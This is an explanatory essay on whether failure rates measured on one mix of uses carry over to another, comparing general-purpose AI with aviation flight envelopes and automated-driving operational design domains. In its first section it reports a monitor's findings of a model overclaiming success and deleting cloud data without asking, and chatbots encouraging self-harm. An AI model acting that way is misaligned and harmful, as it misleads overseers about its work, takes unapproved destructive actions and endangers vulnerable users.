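# Does a failure rate measured on one mix of uses apply to another? General-purpose AI and the missing operating envelope

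## What does an AI failure rate measure, and for whom?

A failure rate is the number of failures of a stated kind divided by the amount of use in which they could have occurred. Airlines count accidents per flight hour or per departure, health departments count deaths per thousand residents, and AI developers now publish comparable figures for their models, such as the share of coding tasks in which a model oversteps its instructions. People about to use, sell or regulate a model want these figures so they can know how often it will go wrong. Whether a published rate helps them depends on how closely the use it was measured on resembles the use they have in mind.

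For most machines, it is fairly easy to judge whether test conditions resemble the conditions of use, because the machine is built for a particular job. A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and is released without one fixed purpose. *General-purpose AI models*, a guidance page from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the similar legal definition in the European Union's AI Act, which requires a model to display "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". One such model may fix a programmer's code, explain a blood test to a patient and keep a lonely teenager company. An aircraft has an operating envelope, meaning stated limits within which its makers have shown that it works acceptably and outside which nobody may use it. General-purpose models mostly have none, so their failure rates are not tied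 to any agreed set of conditions.

### The two halves of the fraction

The numerator of a failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September 2026 model, reports a test on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees' past work. The new model redid the final turn of each task, and an automated monitor graded any misaligned behavior by severity. The monitor raised flags at severity 1 or 2, which include overstated confidence and overclaimed success, in 13.62% of tasks. At severity 3 or higher, which covers acts such as deleting cloud data without asking, it raised 34 flags, or 0.063%. The first rate is more than 200 times the second, although both come from the same model and tasks.

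The denominator of a failure rate is exposure, the amount of use that the number of failures is divided by. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Public health has long used the same idea. The Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Crude Rates* defines the population at risk as everyone to whom an event could have happened, "whether it did or not". A count of failures is very hard to interpret without knowing the exposure. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) points out that a doubling of reported AI harms could mean that systems fail more often, that reporting has improved, that detection has improved, or that twice as much AI is in use.

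The kind of use could also change while the amount of use stays level, and a good count of total exposure doesn't rule that out.

### The average as a weighted sum

A stratum is one group of uses, defined by user, task or setting, that gets a failure rate of its own. The use mix is the set of shares that the strata take of total use. Suppose stratum *i* has exposure Eᵢ and produces Fᵢ failures. Its rate is rᵢ = Fᵢ/Eᵢ, and its share of use is wᵢ = Eᵢ/E, where E is the exposure of all strata together. Dividing all failures by all exposure gives the average rate R:

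R = (F₁ + F₂ + …)/E = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … = Σ wᵢrᵢ

The middle step works because Fᵢ/E equals (Eᵢ/E) × (Fᵢ/Eᵢ). This identity assumes nothing about AI or human behavior, and it holds for any division of use into groups that do not overlap and together cover all use. Epidemiologists call the average a crude rate and have relied on this relation for decades. Miettinen's textbook chapter *Crude, Adjusted, and Standardized Rates* describes it as "fundamental to all understanding" of rates.

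The same identity applies to tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, imagine an agent that faces one task 75% of the time and succeeds at it with probability 0.2, and faces another 25% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.8. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. With the two shares swapped, the same agent's success rate is 0.65.

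A second invented example is closer to how people use chatbots. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in 10 of every 100,000 everyday conversations about writing and coding, 100 of every 100,000 about health or law, and 2,000 of every 100,000 with people in acute distress. One company sells it to the public as a general assistant, whose conversations follow mix A, and another sells it as a companionship app, whose conversations follow mix B.

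| Stratum | Failures per 100,000 conversations | Share in mix A | Contribution to average A | Share in mix B | Contribution to average B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and coding | 10 | 90% | 9.0 | 60% | 6.0 |
| Health and law | 100 | 9.8% | 9.8 | 35% | 35.0 |
| Acute distress | 2,000 | 0.2% | 4.0 | 5% | 100.0 |
| All conversations | | 100% | **22.8** | 100% | **141.0** |

The averages differ about sixfold, although the model is identical. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would probably conclude that the companionship company had chosen a worse model or configured it carelessly. If the company then improved the model enough to halve every rate in the second column, its average would fall to 70.5, still three times that of the general assistant running the unimproved version.

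In this example, a service with 10 million conversations a month would produce 2,280 failures under mix A and 14,100 under mix B. If its users shifted from mix A to mix B, failures would rise about sixfold, even if the volume of use and the model's behavior in each stratum stayed the same.

### Whose risk the average describes

Almost nobody who uses the general assistant faces its average risk of 22.8 in 100,000 conversations. The risk is one in 10,000 for a programmer and one in 50 for a person in acute distress. The average is the right figure for someone concerned with all conversations at once, such as an operator who must staff a complaints desk or a regulator who wants the total burden of harm, but not for a parent wondering whether a troubled son should use the service.

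Gans (2026) builds an economic theory on this difference in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. In his account, users care about reliability at the task in front of them but usually see only a coarse measure of overall quality. He compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with equal numbers of safe 2-meter spans and sagging 8-meter spans. An engineer who counts each span once finds an average length of 5 meters. A person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span length they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Both averages are correct, but they weight the same spans differently, as mixes A and B do with the same strata.

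Gans concludes that a benchmark average tends to overstate how well a model will perform for its users, because more of their tasks fall where the model is weak than the benchmark's do. This assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly across the range of possible tasks. As Gans allows in a later part of the theory, people who know where a model is weak can avoid using it there, and their results may then be better than the benchmark average. Whether the average is too high or too low therefore depends on who is using the model and what they know about it.

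### Turns, conversations, users and months

Every rate in the table above is per conversation, but the same behavior gives very different numbers when measured per reply or per user. Suppose a chatbot fails in one reply out of 10,000, independently each time. The probability that a conversation with 20 replies contains at least one failure is then 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰, which is about 0.2%, or one conversation in 500. Someone who has 30 such conversations in a month has about a 5.8% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is roughly one user in 17. A company could truthfully publish any of these three rates. If failures cluster in the conversations of a few people, as seems likely for the more serious kinds, the share of users affected will be lower than this calculation suggests, and it cannot be calculated from the rate per reply alone.

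OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports estimates in two units, the share of users active in a given week and the share of messages. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of users and in 0.01% of messages. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For suicide they were 0.15% and 0.05%, but the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

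These figures are shares of use, not failure rates. They estimate the *w* in the weighted sum for some of the strata where a failure could do most damage, and they show that the use mix depends on the unit counted. In the invented example, if conversations with people in acute distress ran ten times as long as the others, they would make up 0.2% of conversations in mix A but about 2% of replies. Multiplying a share of users by a failure rate per message would therefore give a meaningless number.

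Some of the choices are less visible, such as which messages to score. In most of the safety tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI scores the model's final response. In its simulated long conversations about mental health, it scores every assistant message and reports the share that comply with policy. Only the second method would count a bad reply in the middle of a conversation that ends with a good one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which describes a way to forecast failures from past traffic, uses rates per message.

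Medicine offers even more choices of denominator. An AI system in a hospital might generate hundreds of outputs during one patient's stay, most of them never seen by a clinician. Santoro sets out three options: every output, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. For the same harms, counting outputs gives the lowest rate and counting encounters the highest when one encounter involves many outputs. Each denominator also implies a different view of who is responsible.

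Exposure can also be measured in time. Miettinen gives the example of a population that averaged 556,100 people and had 14,000 deaths over five years, a rate of 5.0 deaths per 1,000 person-years. The chatbot equivalent would be failures per user-month. This rate describes how often subscribers experience failures, but it is a poor guide to whether the model has improved because it also rises when people use the chatbot more.

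No denominator is correct for every purpose, so readers need to know which one a failure rate uses. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that makes it explicit: among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [harmful events] per [period]? Their worked example asks in how many US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm the system encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They estimate that this happened in 2.4 million of about 4 million such conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of about 12 million in 2025. The number of bad conversations therefore rose by about two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to about a third. A suicide-prevention charity planning its staffing would need the number, while an engineer asking whether the safeguards had improved would need the share.

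The levels are doubtful, however, for a reason that applies well beyond this case. No public source records how often chatbots respond badly in ordinary conversations about self-harm, so Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published scores for "challenging" ones. OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and it warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The estimate therefore applies a failure rate measured on one mix of conversations to a different mix. The downward trend would still hold if the hard conversations exaggerated the failure rate by the same proportion in both years, which may be so, but the estimate of millions of bad conversations is probably too high.

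### From the tested mix to the target deployment

The step that Mengesha and colleagues took is common and often unavoidable. Developers test a model on the conversations they have, but the people who rely on the result care about a target deployment, meaning the users, tasks and settings that a safety claim covers. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that a description of those conditions is part of the claim itself and should not be a qualification added afterward. On that view, "22.8 failures per 100,000 conversations" is an incomplete claim. OpenAI similarly presents its coding figures as a signal about use inside the company, not a direct measure of safety outside it, because the two kinds of use differ.

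Milletarì and Kundu note that repeated attempts can make the estimate for a fixed set of tasks arbitrarily precise, but cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix. If the general assistant's owner ran another 10 million conversations in the proportions of mix A, the estimate would converge on 22.8, and the companionship company still would not know that its own figure is 141.

In the invented example, anyone can reweight the failure rates for a new mix of uses because the table lists every share and every rate. Real developers rarely have such a table. They may not know the shares, or may have too few conversations in the dangerous stratum to estimate its rate. "Acute distress" after months of nightly conversation on a companionship app may also differ from acute distress in a general assistant, and have a different failure rate. What must someone know about two mixes of use before quoting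 a rate from one for the other?

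## How does aviation tie an accident rate to a kind of flying?

Regulators approve each type of airplane for stated conditions, and statisticians count accidents separately by operation, region and phase of flight. The approved conditions show whether a planned flight resembles the flying for which engineers tested the airplane, but they do not give an accident rate. Calculating a rate for each kind of flying requires a count of the flights as well as the accidents.

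### The flight envelope

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, maneuvering forces, altitudes and loadings within which a manufacturer has shown that an airplane flies safely. The US rules for airliners are in *Airworthiness Standards*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Section 25.333 starts from a diagram that plots load factor against airspeed. Load factor is the upward force of the air on the airplane divided by the airplane's weight. It equals 1 in steady level flight and rises when the pilot pulls up or turns steeply.

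A formula gives the upper edge of the diagram. If W is the maximum takeoff weight in pounds, the structure must withstand a load factor of at least

n = 2.1 + 24,000/(W + 10,000)

The result must be at least 2.5 and need not exceed 3.8. The formula gives 2.9 for an airplane of 20,000 pounds and exactly 2.5 for one of 50,000 pounds, so 2.5 is the minimum for every heavier airliner.

At low speeds, the wing's maximum lift limits the load factor. That lift grows with the square of speed, so a wing that can just support the airplane's weight at its stalling speed can support 2.5 times that weight at √2.5, or about 1.6, times the stalling speed. Below that speed, the wing stalls before the load factor reaches 2.5. At high speeds, the diagram ends at the design dive speed, and the maximum operating speed must be far enough below it that a crew is very unlikely to reach it by accident. One way to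 calculate the margin is to assume that an upset sends the airplane along a path 7.5 degrees below its original one for 20 seconds before the crew pulls up.

Manufacturers must then prove that the airplane is strong enough everywhere on and within these boundaries. The structure has to bear the largest expected load without harmful permanent bending, and 1.5 times that load for at least three seconds without failing. Engineers may rely on analysis alone only for kinds of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable. Otherwise they must load the structure physically. Flight tests cover stability, control and stalling at altitudes up to the highest expected in service, using methods set out in the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018). (The FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US flying.)

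The rules require a systematic check of the probable combinations of weight and balance only where engineers cannot reasonably infer the result from combinations they have already examined. Engineers can make these inferences because they understand well how the forces on an airplane depend on its speed, weight and balance.

An airplane's maximum weight cannot exceed what the manufacturer chose, what the structure and flight tests support, or what the noise rules allow. Its center of gravity must stay within the range for which the manufacturer has proved both strength and handling.

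### From the certificate to the pilot

Sections 25.1501 to 25.1533 turn these results into operating limitations, including the extremes of altitude and air temperature in which the airplane may fly. Section 25.1525 adds "kinds of operation", which depend on the airplane's category and equipment. The eCFR defines a category as a grouping of aircraft by intended use or operating limitations. An older rule for small airplanes, *Kinds of operation*, gives more concrete examples: flight by sight or by instruments, by day or by night, and in icing. This list is closer to an operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to work, than the diagram of forces is.

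Some limits even depend on why the aircraft is flying. *Restricted Category Civil Aircraft*, a rule that the flight school Angle of Attack reprints, allows a restricted-category aircraft to fly only for the special purpose it was certified for and for closely related work, such as training crews for that purpose.

The icing rules also cover airplanes that leave their approved conditions by accident. An airliner may be approved for some forms of icing and not others. Its crew must not enter the unapproved forms on purpose, and must leave all icing if they meet one. For airliners under 60,000 pounds, and for larger ones with a certain type of flight control, the manufacturer must also show that the airplane can fly safely while it gets out. The tests therefore extend somewhat beyond the conditions in which the airplane is approved to operate.

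All of these limits go into the airplane's flight manual, in approved pages that the manufacturer must keep distinct from any unapproved material. Red lines on the engine instruments mark some of the limits. Section 91.9, in eCFR's *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements*, prohibits anyone from operating a civil aircraft without complying with them. The section's one exception allows certain helicopters at heliports built over water to pass briefly through a prohibited combination of height and speed during takeoff or landing, provided they could ditch safely.

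### Extra approval for long flights on two engines

An ocean crossing on two engines is riskier than a similar flight over land because an engine may fail hours from a runway. US airlines therefore need special approval to fly a two-engine airplane on any route that takes it more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport, measured at its speed on one engine. For passenger airplanes with more than two engines, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airplane limitations* (2011) puts the threshold at 180 minutes.

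The approval system for these flights is called ETOPS, and the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how it grew. The agency first allowed 75 minutes, in the Caribbean, in 1977. It raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes, but only in the North Pacific and only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight.

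The FAA approves the combination of airframe and engine separately from the airline that will fly it. Under the 1988 guidance, the airplane needed at least three independent electrical generators, and its cargo fire suppression system had to last through the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. The airline had to satisfy the FAA about its maintenance, flight dispatch and crew training.

Under the guidance, the airplane and engine combination also normally needed at least 250,000 engine-hours of service. The expected failure rate was about 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120-minute flights and no more than 0.02 for 180-minute flights. Over 250,000 engine-hours, those rates amount to about 12 and 5 shutdowns. The FAA also examines what caused each shutdown and requires corrections, which makes sense because such small counts give rather imprecise rates.

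A rough calculation, much simpler than a full risk model, shows why longer diversions call for more reliable engines. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the remaining engine has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of stopping during a three-hour diversion. At 0.05, the chance is about 1 in 6,700. Both figures assume that the two engines fail independently. Contaminated fuel, or the same maintenance mistake on both engines, would violate that assumption.

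ETOPS is an unusually clear case of a rate measured on one kind of flying being used as evidence about another. The FAA could approve an airplane for longer routes based on its engine shutdown rate on shorter ones. This is plausible because an engine does much the same work cruising over the Atlantic as over Kansas. Being farther from an airport mainly changes what happens after a failure, and the FAA covered that with separate requirements, such as longer-lasting fire suppression.

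Approval also depends on the rate staying low. The FAA's current *Appendix K* measures the rate as a rolling 12-month average across the world fleet. The agency can withdraw an approval if it finds an unsafe condition. By 2004, two-engine ETOPS flights had grown from fewer than 1,000 a month to more than 1,000 a day, and engines were shutting down less than half as often as in the 1980s. For the Boeing 777, the FAA created a way to get approval without the usual service record.

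### Fatal accidents by phase of flight

Boeing's annual accident statistics, published since 1969, divide flying differently, by phase of flight. The latest edition, *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), covers 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025 and estimates how much of a 1.5-hour flight each phase takes. The last column below divides the number of accidents in each phase by that phase's share of flight time.

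| Phase | Share of flight time | Fatal accidents | Deaths on board | Fatal accidents per 1% of flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, loading, towing, taxiing | not included | 2 | 0 | – |
| Takeoff | 1% | 5 | 177 | 5.0 |
| Initial climb | 1% | 2 | 17 | 2.0 |
| Climb | 14% | 3 | 347 | 0.21 |
| Cruise | 57% | 3 | 68 | 0.05 |
| Descent | 11% | 1 | 71 | 0.09 |
| Initial approach | 12% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
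| Final approach | 3% | 4 | 165 | 1.3 |
| Landing | 1% | 11 | 270 | 11.0 |

Landing accounts for 35% of fatal accidents and about 1% of flight time, while cruise accounts for 10% of fatal accidents and 57% of flight time. The rate of fatal accidents per minute is therefore about 200 times as high in landing as in cruise, since (35/1) ÷ (10/57) ≈ 200. Airbus' *Accidents by Flight Phase* attributes the difficulty of approach and landing to the combination of navigation, changes in the airplane's configuration, radio communication, crowded airspace and bad weather.

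The ratio of 200 is very rough. Boeing rounds the landing share to a whole percent, so the true share could be from 0.5% to 1.5%. With the counts in the table, that range alone would put the ratio between about 140 and 420. There were also only three fatal accidents in cruise, so one more would have cut the ratio by a quarter.

The ratio also depends on the assumed length of the flight. Boeing's estimate assumes 1.5 hours, but its 2025 totals of 78.3 million flight-hours and 33.1 million departures give an average of about 2.4 hours per flight. If all the extra time is spent in cruise, cruise lasts about twice as long as the estimate assumes, and the ratio roughly doubles. Landing is clearly far more dangerous per minute than cruise, but the data are not precise enough to establish that it is 200 times more dangerous.

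### Hours and departures

Every flight has one takeoff and one landing, however long it lasts. In Boeing's data, 28 of the 31 fatal accidents happened outside cruise. Suppose an airline doubles the cruising time of a 1.5-hour flight and changes nothing else. Fatal accidents per departure would rise by about 10%, because each flight would spend twice as long in cruise. But the flight would take 57% longer, so fatal accidents per hour would fall by about 30%. Whether the longer flights count as safer therefore depends on whether accidents are measured per departure or per hour.

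Boeing calculates accident rates per departure because accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with flight-hours. The choice also affects trends. The average flight in Boeing's records since 1959 lasted just under two hours, while the average flight in 2025 lasted about 2.4 hours. If the risk per departure were the same at both lengths, the risk per hour would be about 17% lower for the longer flights, without any improvement in airplanes or crews.

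The choice between the two denominators can also change how one kind of operation compares with another. US regulations divide civil flying mainly into airline service under Part 121, commuter and charter service under Part 135, and general aviation, which includes private trips, flying lessons and crop spraying. In an old comparison by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, the commuter accident rate was 2.3 times the airline rate per departure and about 8 times the airline rate per hour. Those figures are now out of date. The two ratios differ because the average airline flight in that comparison must have lasted about 3.5 times as long as the average commuter flight (8 divided by 2.3).

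Someone deciding whether to make a particular trip would do better with the accident rate per departure, because the trip involves a fixed number of takeoffs and landings. A rate per hour is more useful to a pilot who works a set number of hours a month, but only if the flights used to calculate it are about as long as the pilot's own.

### When nobody has counted the flights

Calculating an accident rate for a narrower kind of flying requires a count of exposure, such as departures, for that kind alone, and this count is often missing. Boeing's summary lists accidents by type of operation but does not give departures for each type. From 2016 to 2025, cargo flights had 6 of the 31 fatal accidents, or 19%. Their fatal accident rate would match that of all other flights if cargo made up 19% of departures, but would be about 4.6 times as high if cargo made up 5%. An insurer cannot tell from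 the table alone which share is closer to the truth.

The gap is more serious for charter flying. In a 2024 review of Part 135 operations, the NTSB found the data on flight activity too poor to support reliable accident rates in some segments. Serious accidents are investigated, but an uneventful charter flight may never enter a national count. If the estimate of hours flown is half the true figure, the accident rate comes out twice as high as it should be, even if every accident is counted correctly. A single rate for all of Part 135 would avoid some of this uncertainty, but it would combine helicopter ambulances with business jets.

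Where departures are known, accident rates can reverse the impression given by accident counts. Boeing groups accidents by the airline's home region. From 2016 to 2025, airlines based in Western and Central Africa had 12 accidents, and those based in North America, Central America and the Caribbean had 98. The rates were 23.26 and 1.11 accidents per million departures, respectively, so the Western and Central African airlines had about 21 times the accident rate despite having fewer accidents.

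The African airlines had no fatal accidents in the decade, while the American group had eight, a rate of 0.09 per million departures. This does not show that the African airlines are as safe as the American ones, because they made too few flights. Their 12 accidents, at 23.26 per million departures, imply only about 516,000 departures in the whole decade. Even a true rate of 5.8 fatal accidents per million would produce none in that many departures about 5% of the time. The record is still good evidence of improvement on the previous decade, when the African airlines' fatal accident rate was 14.70 per million.

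These rates also depend on which accidents and airplanes are included. Boeing counts commercial jets heavier than 60,000 pounds, leaving out those built in China and the former Soviet Union for lack of data. It counted 31 fatal accidents in ten years, or about three a year. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), which evidently covers a much wider range of airliners, gives an average of 11.8 fatal accidents a year from 2020 to 2024.

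Boeing also leaves out accidents that an international study group has classified as unknown or undetermined. One of them is the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 241 of the 242 people on board. Boeing counts 67 deaths on board in 2025, and including this crash would raise the total to 308. Boeing may add it later, as it recently did with a 2016 EgyptAir crash after the study group assigned that crash a cause.

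### Accidents inside the envelope

An airplane can have an accident without leaving its flight envelope. Of the 36 accidents that Boeing lists for 2025, 10 happened while the airplane was parked or taxiing. In Munich a ground vehicle ran into a parked jet, and in Busan a cabin fire destroyed another. A parked airplane isn't exceeding any speed or altitude limit. Ten more airplanes struck their tails on the runway during landing. Boeing's one-line descriptions rarely show whether a crew had exceeded a limit.

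The deadliest accident on the list was a collision between an airliner approaching Washington's airport and a US Army helicopter, which killed 67 people. Limits on speed, weight and altitude offer little protection against hitting another aircraft. They also don't cover every way a pilot can damage a sound airplane. Flight manuals must warn that rapid, large, alternating control movements may break the structure at any speed, even below the published maneuvering limit.

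The envelope describes what the airplane can withstand, but an accident rate also depends on the crew, the airport, the traffic and the weather. Two airlines can fly the same model within the same approved limits and still have different accident rates, so a passenger who wants to know the risk needs figures for the kind of flying the airline does.

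## What did automated driving add with the operational design domain?

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to work. It resembles an airplane's flight envelope and operating limitations, but it describes the surroundings in much more detail. It also comes with rules for what the vehicle must do when those conditions no longer hold. Like a flight envelope, an ODD does not include an accident rate, so researchers have had to count crashes and miles and decide which human driving makes a fair comparison.

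### Roads, weather and traffic

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. As quoted in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), the standard defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions may include limits on the environment, geography, time of day, traffic or type of road. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that works only inside a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

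SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international edition of J3016, assigns each feature a level and, where one applies, an operational design domain (ODD), so one car can have features with different levels and ODDs. At levels 3 and 4, the car drives itself within its ODD, but only level 3 requires a person to be ready to take over. A level 5 car, which does not exist yet, would have no ODD limits.

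The International Organization for Standardization provides a common vocabulary for these conditions in its standard 34503. ISO (2023) divides them into three groups:

- Scenery is everything that stays in place, including lanes, road surfaces, junctions, signs and temporary structures.
- Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and data connectivity.
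- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

The standard calls for objective boundaries, so a developer who excludes "heavy rain" should specify how much rain counts as heavy.

The ODD of Waymo, the driverless taxi company, shows how such limits change. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes driverless service around Phoenix on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, day and night, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) reports that by June 2024 the ODD included nearly all roads up to 50 mph except freeways and similar limited-access roads. It still excluded fog, rain and blowing sand above certain thresholds.

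ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, meaning the real conditions in which people expect the vehicle to operate. These conditions may include things the ODD leaves out. ISO accepts that no practical ODD can list everything a vehicle might meet, so the vehicle also needs a plan for leaving its ODD.

### What the vehicle must do at the boundary

A trained pilot has the flight manual and a legal duty to stay within its limits. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no such training and probably couldn't tell whether fog had exceeded the vehicle's limit, so the vehicle has to keep to its limits itself. Guidance from the University of York requires the vehicle to operate safely within its defined conditions and to detect when they no longer hold. It must then hand control to a human driver or reach a "minimum risk condition", such as a stop in a safe place.

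At level 3, the person in the driver's seat is supposed to take over. If that person doesn't, the car may do something cruder, such as stop in its lane. A level 4 car must reach the minimum risk condition on its own. Waymo's cars can request information about a confusing scene from a remote worker, but they do not depend on a passenger to drive.

All of this requires the vehicle to detect that it is leaving its ODD. A map can show that a road lies outside the service area, and a sensor can measure rain, but a hazard nobody thought to list is harder to detect. ISO 34503 specifies how to describe an ODD but does not set requirements for monitoring it. It recommends testing vehicles in scenarios outside their ODD to make sure nobody can misuse them there.

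A stopped car can also cause harm, for instance if another driver hits it or it blocks an ambulance. Crash statistics include the collision but not the blocked ambulance.

### Why a national average misleads

Suppose a driverless fleet operates only on the surface streets of a few warm cities and has half the national crash rate. The fleet might drive better than people do, or it might just have easier roads.

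Fatal crash rates vary widely between cities. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), which covers the 50 most populous US urban areas, reports that human drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. The national average is about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's, so a fleet that matched it would be much worse than local drivers in Boston and much better than those in Memphis.

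A restricted ODD does not always make driving easier. Across the 50 areas, surface streets had 2.3 times the fatal crash rate of freeways, so a fleet that stays off freeways excludes some of the safest miles. The same fleet may also avoid dust storms, which presumably helps it.

National crash figures also use different units from fleet figures. A fleet operator counts each of its vehicles that is in a crash, while government summaries often count crashes, which involve about 1.8 vehicles each. Waymo's online Safety Impact hub lists the 2022 US rates as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet would look nearly twice as bad compared with the first rate as with the second.

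Reporting differs too. Until June 2025, federal rules required operators of driverless cars to report any physical contact, however slight, while people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police.

### Matching by county and by place

Waymo's researchers have tried to solve the comparison problem in stages. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective ADS Crash Rate Analysis*, first used police reports and mileage data to calculate human crash rates in the counties where Waymo operated, including only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. (ADS stands for automated driving system.) *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, then compared these rates with Waymo's over 7.14 million driverless miles up to October 2023. Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower than the human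 rate.

Matching by county treats every street in a county alike. Chen and colleagues divided three counties into cells of about 1.3 square kilometers and calculated the human crash rate in each. They then averaged those rates, weighting each cell by its share of 21.9 million miles of Waymo's driving. This is a form of standardization, which means recomputing an average with another population's mix. The result estimates how often people would crash if they drove in the same places as Waymo.

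The adjustment raised the human benchmark for police-reported crashes in San Francisco from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, a factor of 1.38. The factor was 1.14 in Phoenix's county and 1.21 in Los Angeles. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Los Angeles, it was 0.99, which lowered the benchmark slightly, so the adjustment did not always help Waymo.

The multiplier also changed as the service grew. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, and the multiplier was then below 1. It rose above 1 as the cars moved into the busier northeast of the city. A benchmark calculated in January 2023 would have been too low by June 2024, even if human drivers had not changed.

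Chen and colleagues made a first attempt to match the human benchmark to Waymo's driving hours, for San Francisco only and with human traffic data from 2016. Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles between 6:30 PM and 3 AM, and human drivers drove 24.1% of theirs. The human rate of police-reported crashes in that window was 1.25 times the average. Matching the hours raised the benchmark by only 5% to 16% for nonfatal outcomes. But this window combines the early evening with the hours after midnight, and the researchers warned that such coarse groups can hide a real effect.

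### Matching by time of day

*Do time of day and day of week matter*, a later study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used finer data. It combined 2023 state crash and mileage records with hourly traffic volumes from the company Inrix. It covered the counties containing Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and compared human crash rates on surface streets with Waymo's record over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025.

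Human crash rates peaked between midnight and 3:59 AM. Depending on the county and the kind of crash, they were 2.00 to 4.82 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times on weekends. People who drove in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's fleet would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash involvement rate of human drivers overall.

According to Waymo, only 1.5% of miles driven by humans fall in those overnight hours, and its fleet's share is about four times as large. If the overnight crash rate is five times the average, raising the overnight share of miles from 1.5% to 6% lifts the overall rate by about 18%. The rest of the increase must come from other hours and from location.

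The table gives the study's results against the matched benchmark. The last column is a rough calculation of how far Waymo's rate would be below an unmatched benchmark, using the lowest and highest multipliers. For injury crashes, for example, 0.18 × 1.41 ≈ 0.25, a 75% reduction.

| Crash outcome | Reduction against matched human benchmark | 95% confidence interval | Implied reduction without matching |
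|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 77% to 88% | 69% to 75% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 86% | 80% to 93% | 76% to 80% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% | 78% to 100% | 83% to 86% |

Waymo's rates of any-injury crashes and airbag deployments were significantly lower than those of matched human drivers in every time window. The difference for serious or fatal injuries was significant only from midnight to 3:59 AM and, on weekdays, from 8 PM to midnight. Waymo estimates that it had 359 fewer injury crashes than the matched human drivers would have had, and that 53% of the avoided crashes would have happened between 8 PM and 3:59 AM.

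### Objections to Waymo's comparison

Waymo employees wrote these studies, and their adjustment makes the company look better. Judging by the table, the fleet would still have a much lower crash rate without the matching, so this seems to matter less than it might. Waymo publishes its crash lists and its mileage by cell, so outsiders can check the matching by place.

Some conditions remain unmatched. Nobody has counted human miles in severe fog or rain, so Chen and colleagues could not adjust for the weather that Waymo avoids. They argue that such weather is rare in Waymo's current cities. Streets within a cell can also differ, and driving a taxi, with its pickups and drop-offs, is unlike commuting.

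A more basic objection is that the benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers. Crash rates rise after midnight partly because darkness makes driving harder and partly because more people drive drunk or tired. Matching by hour is right for estimating the effect of replacing typical driving at 2 AM with Waymo's cars. It is less useful to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober, experienced taxi driver, who would probably crash less often than the average driver at that hour.

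Waymo agrees that a comparison with attentive, unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but says that nobody knows how many miles such drivers drive. It cites a study done with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared it with drivers of newer cars. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than that group and 92% fewer than drivers of all cars, so vehicle age explains little of the gap.

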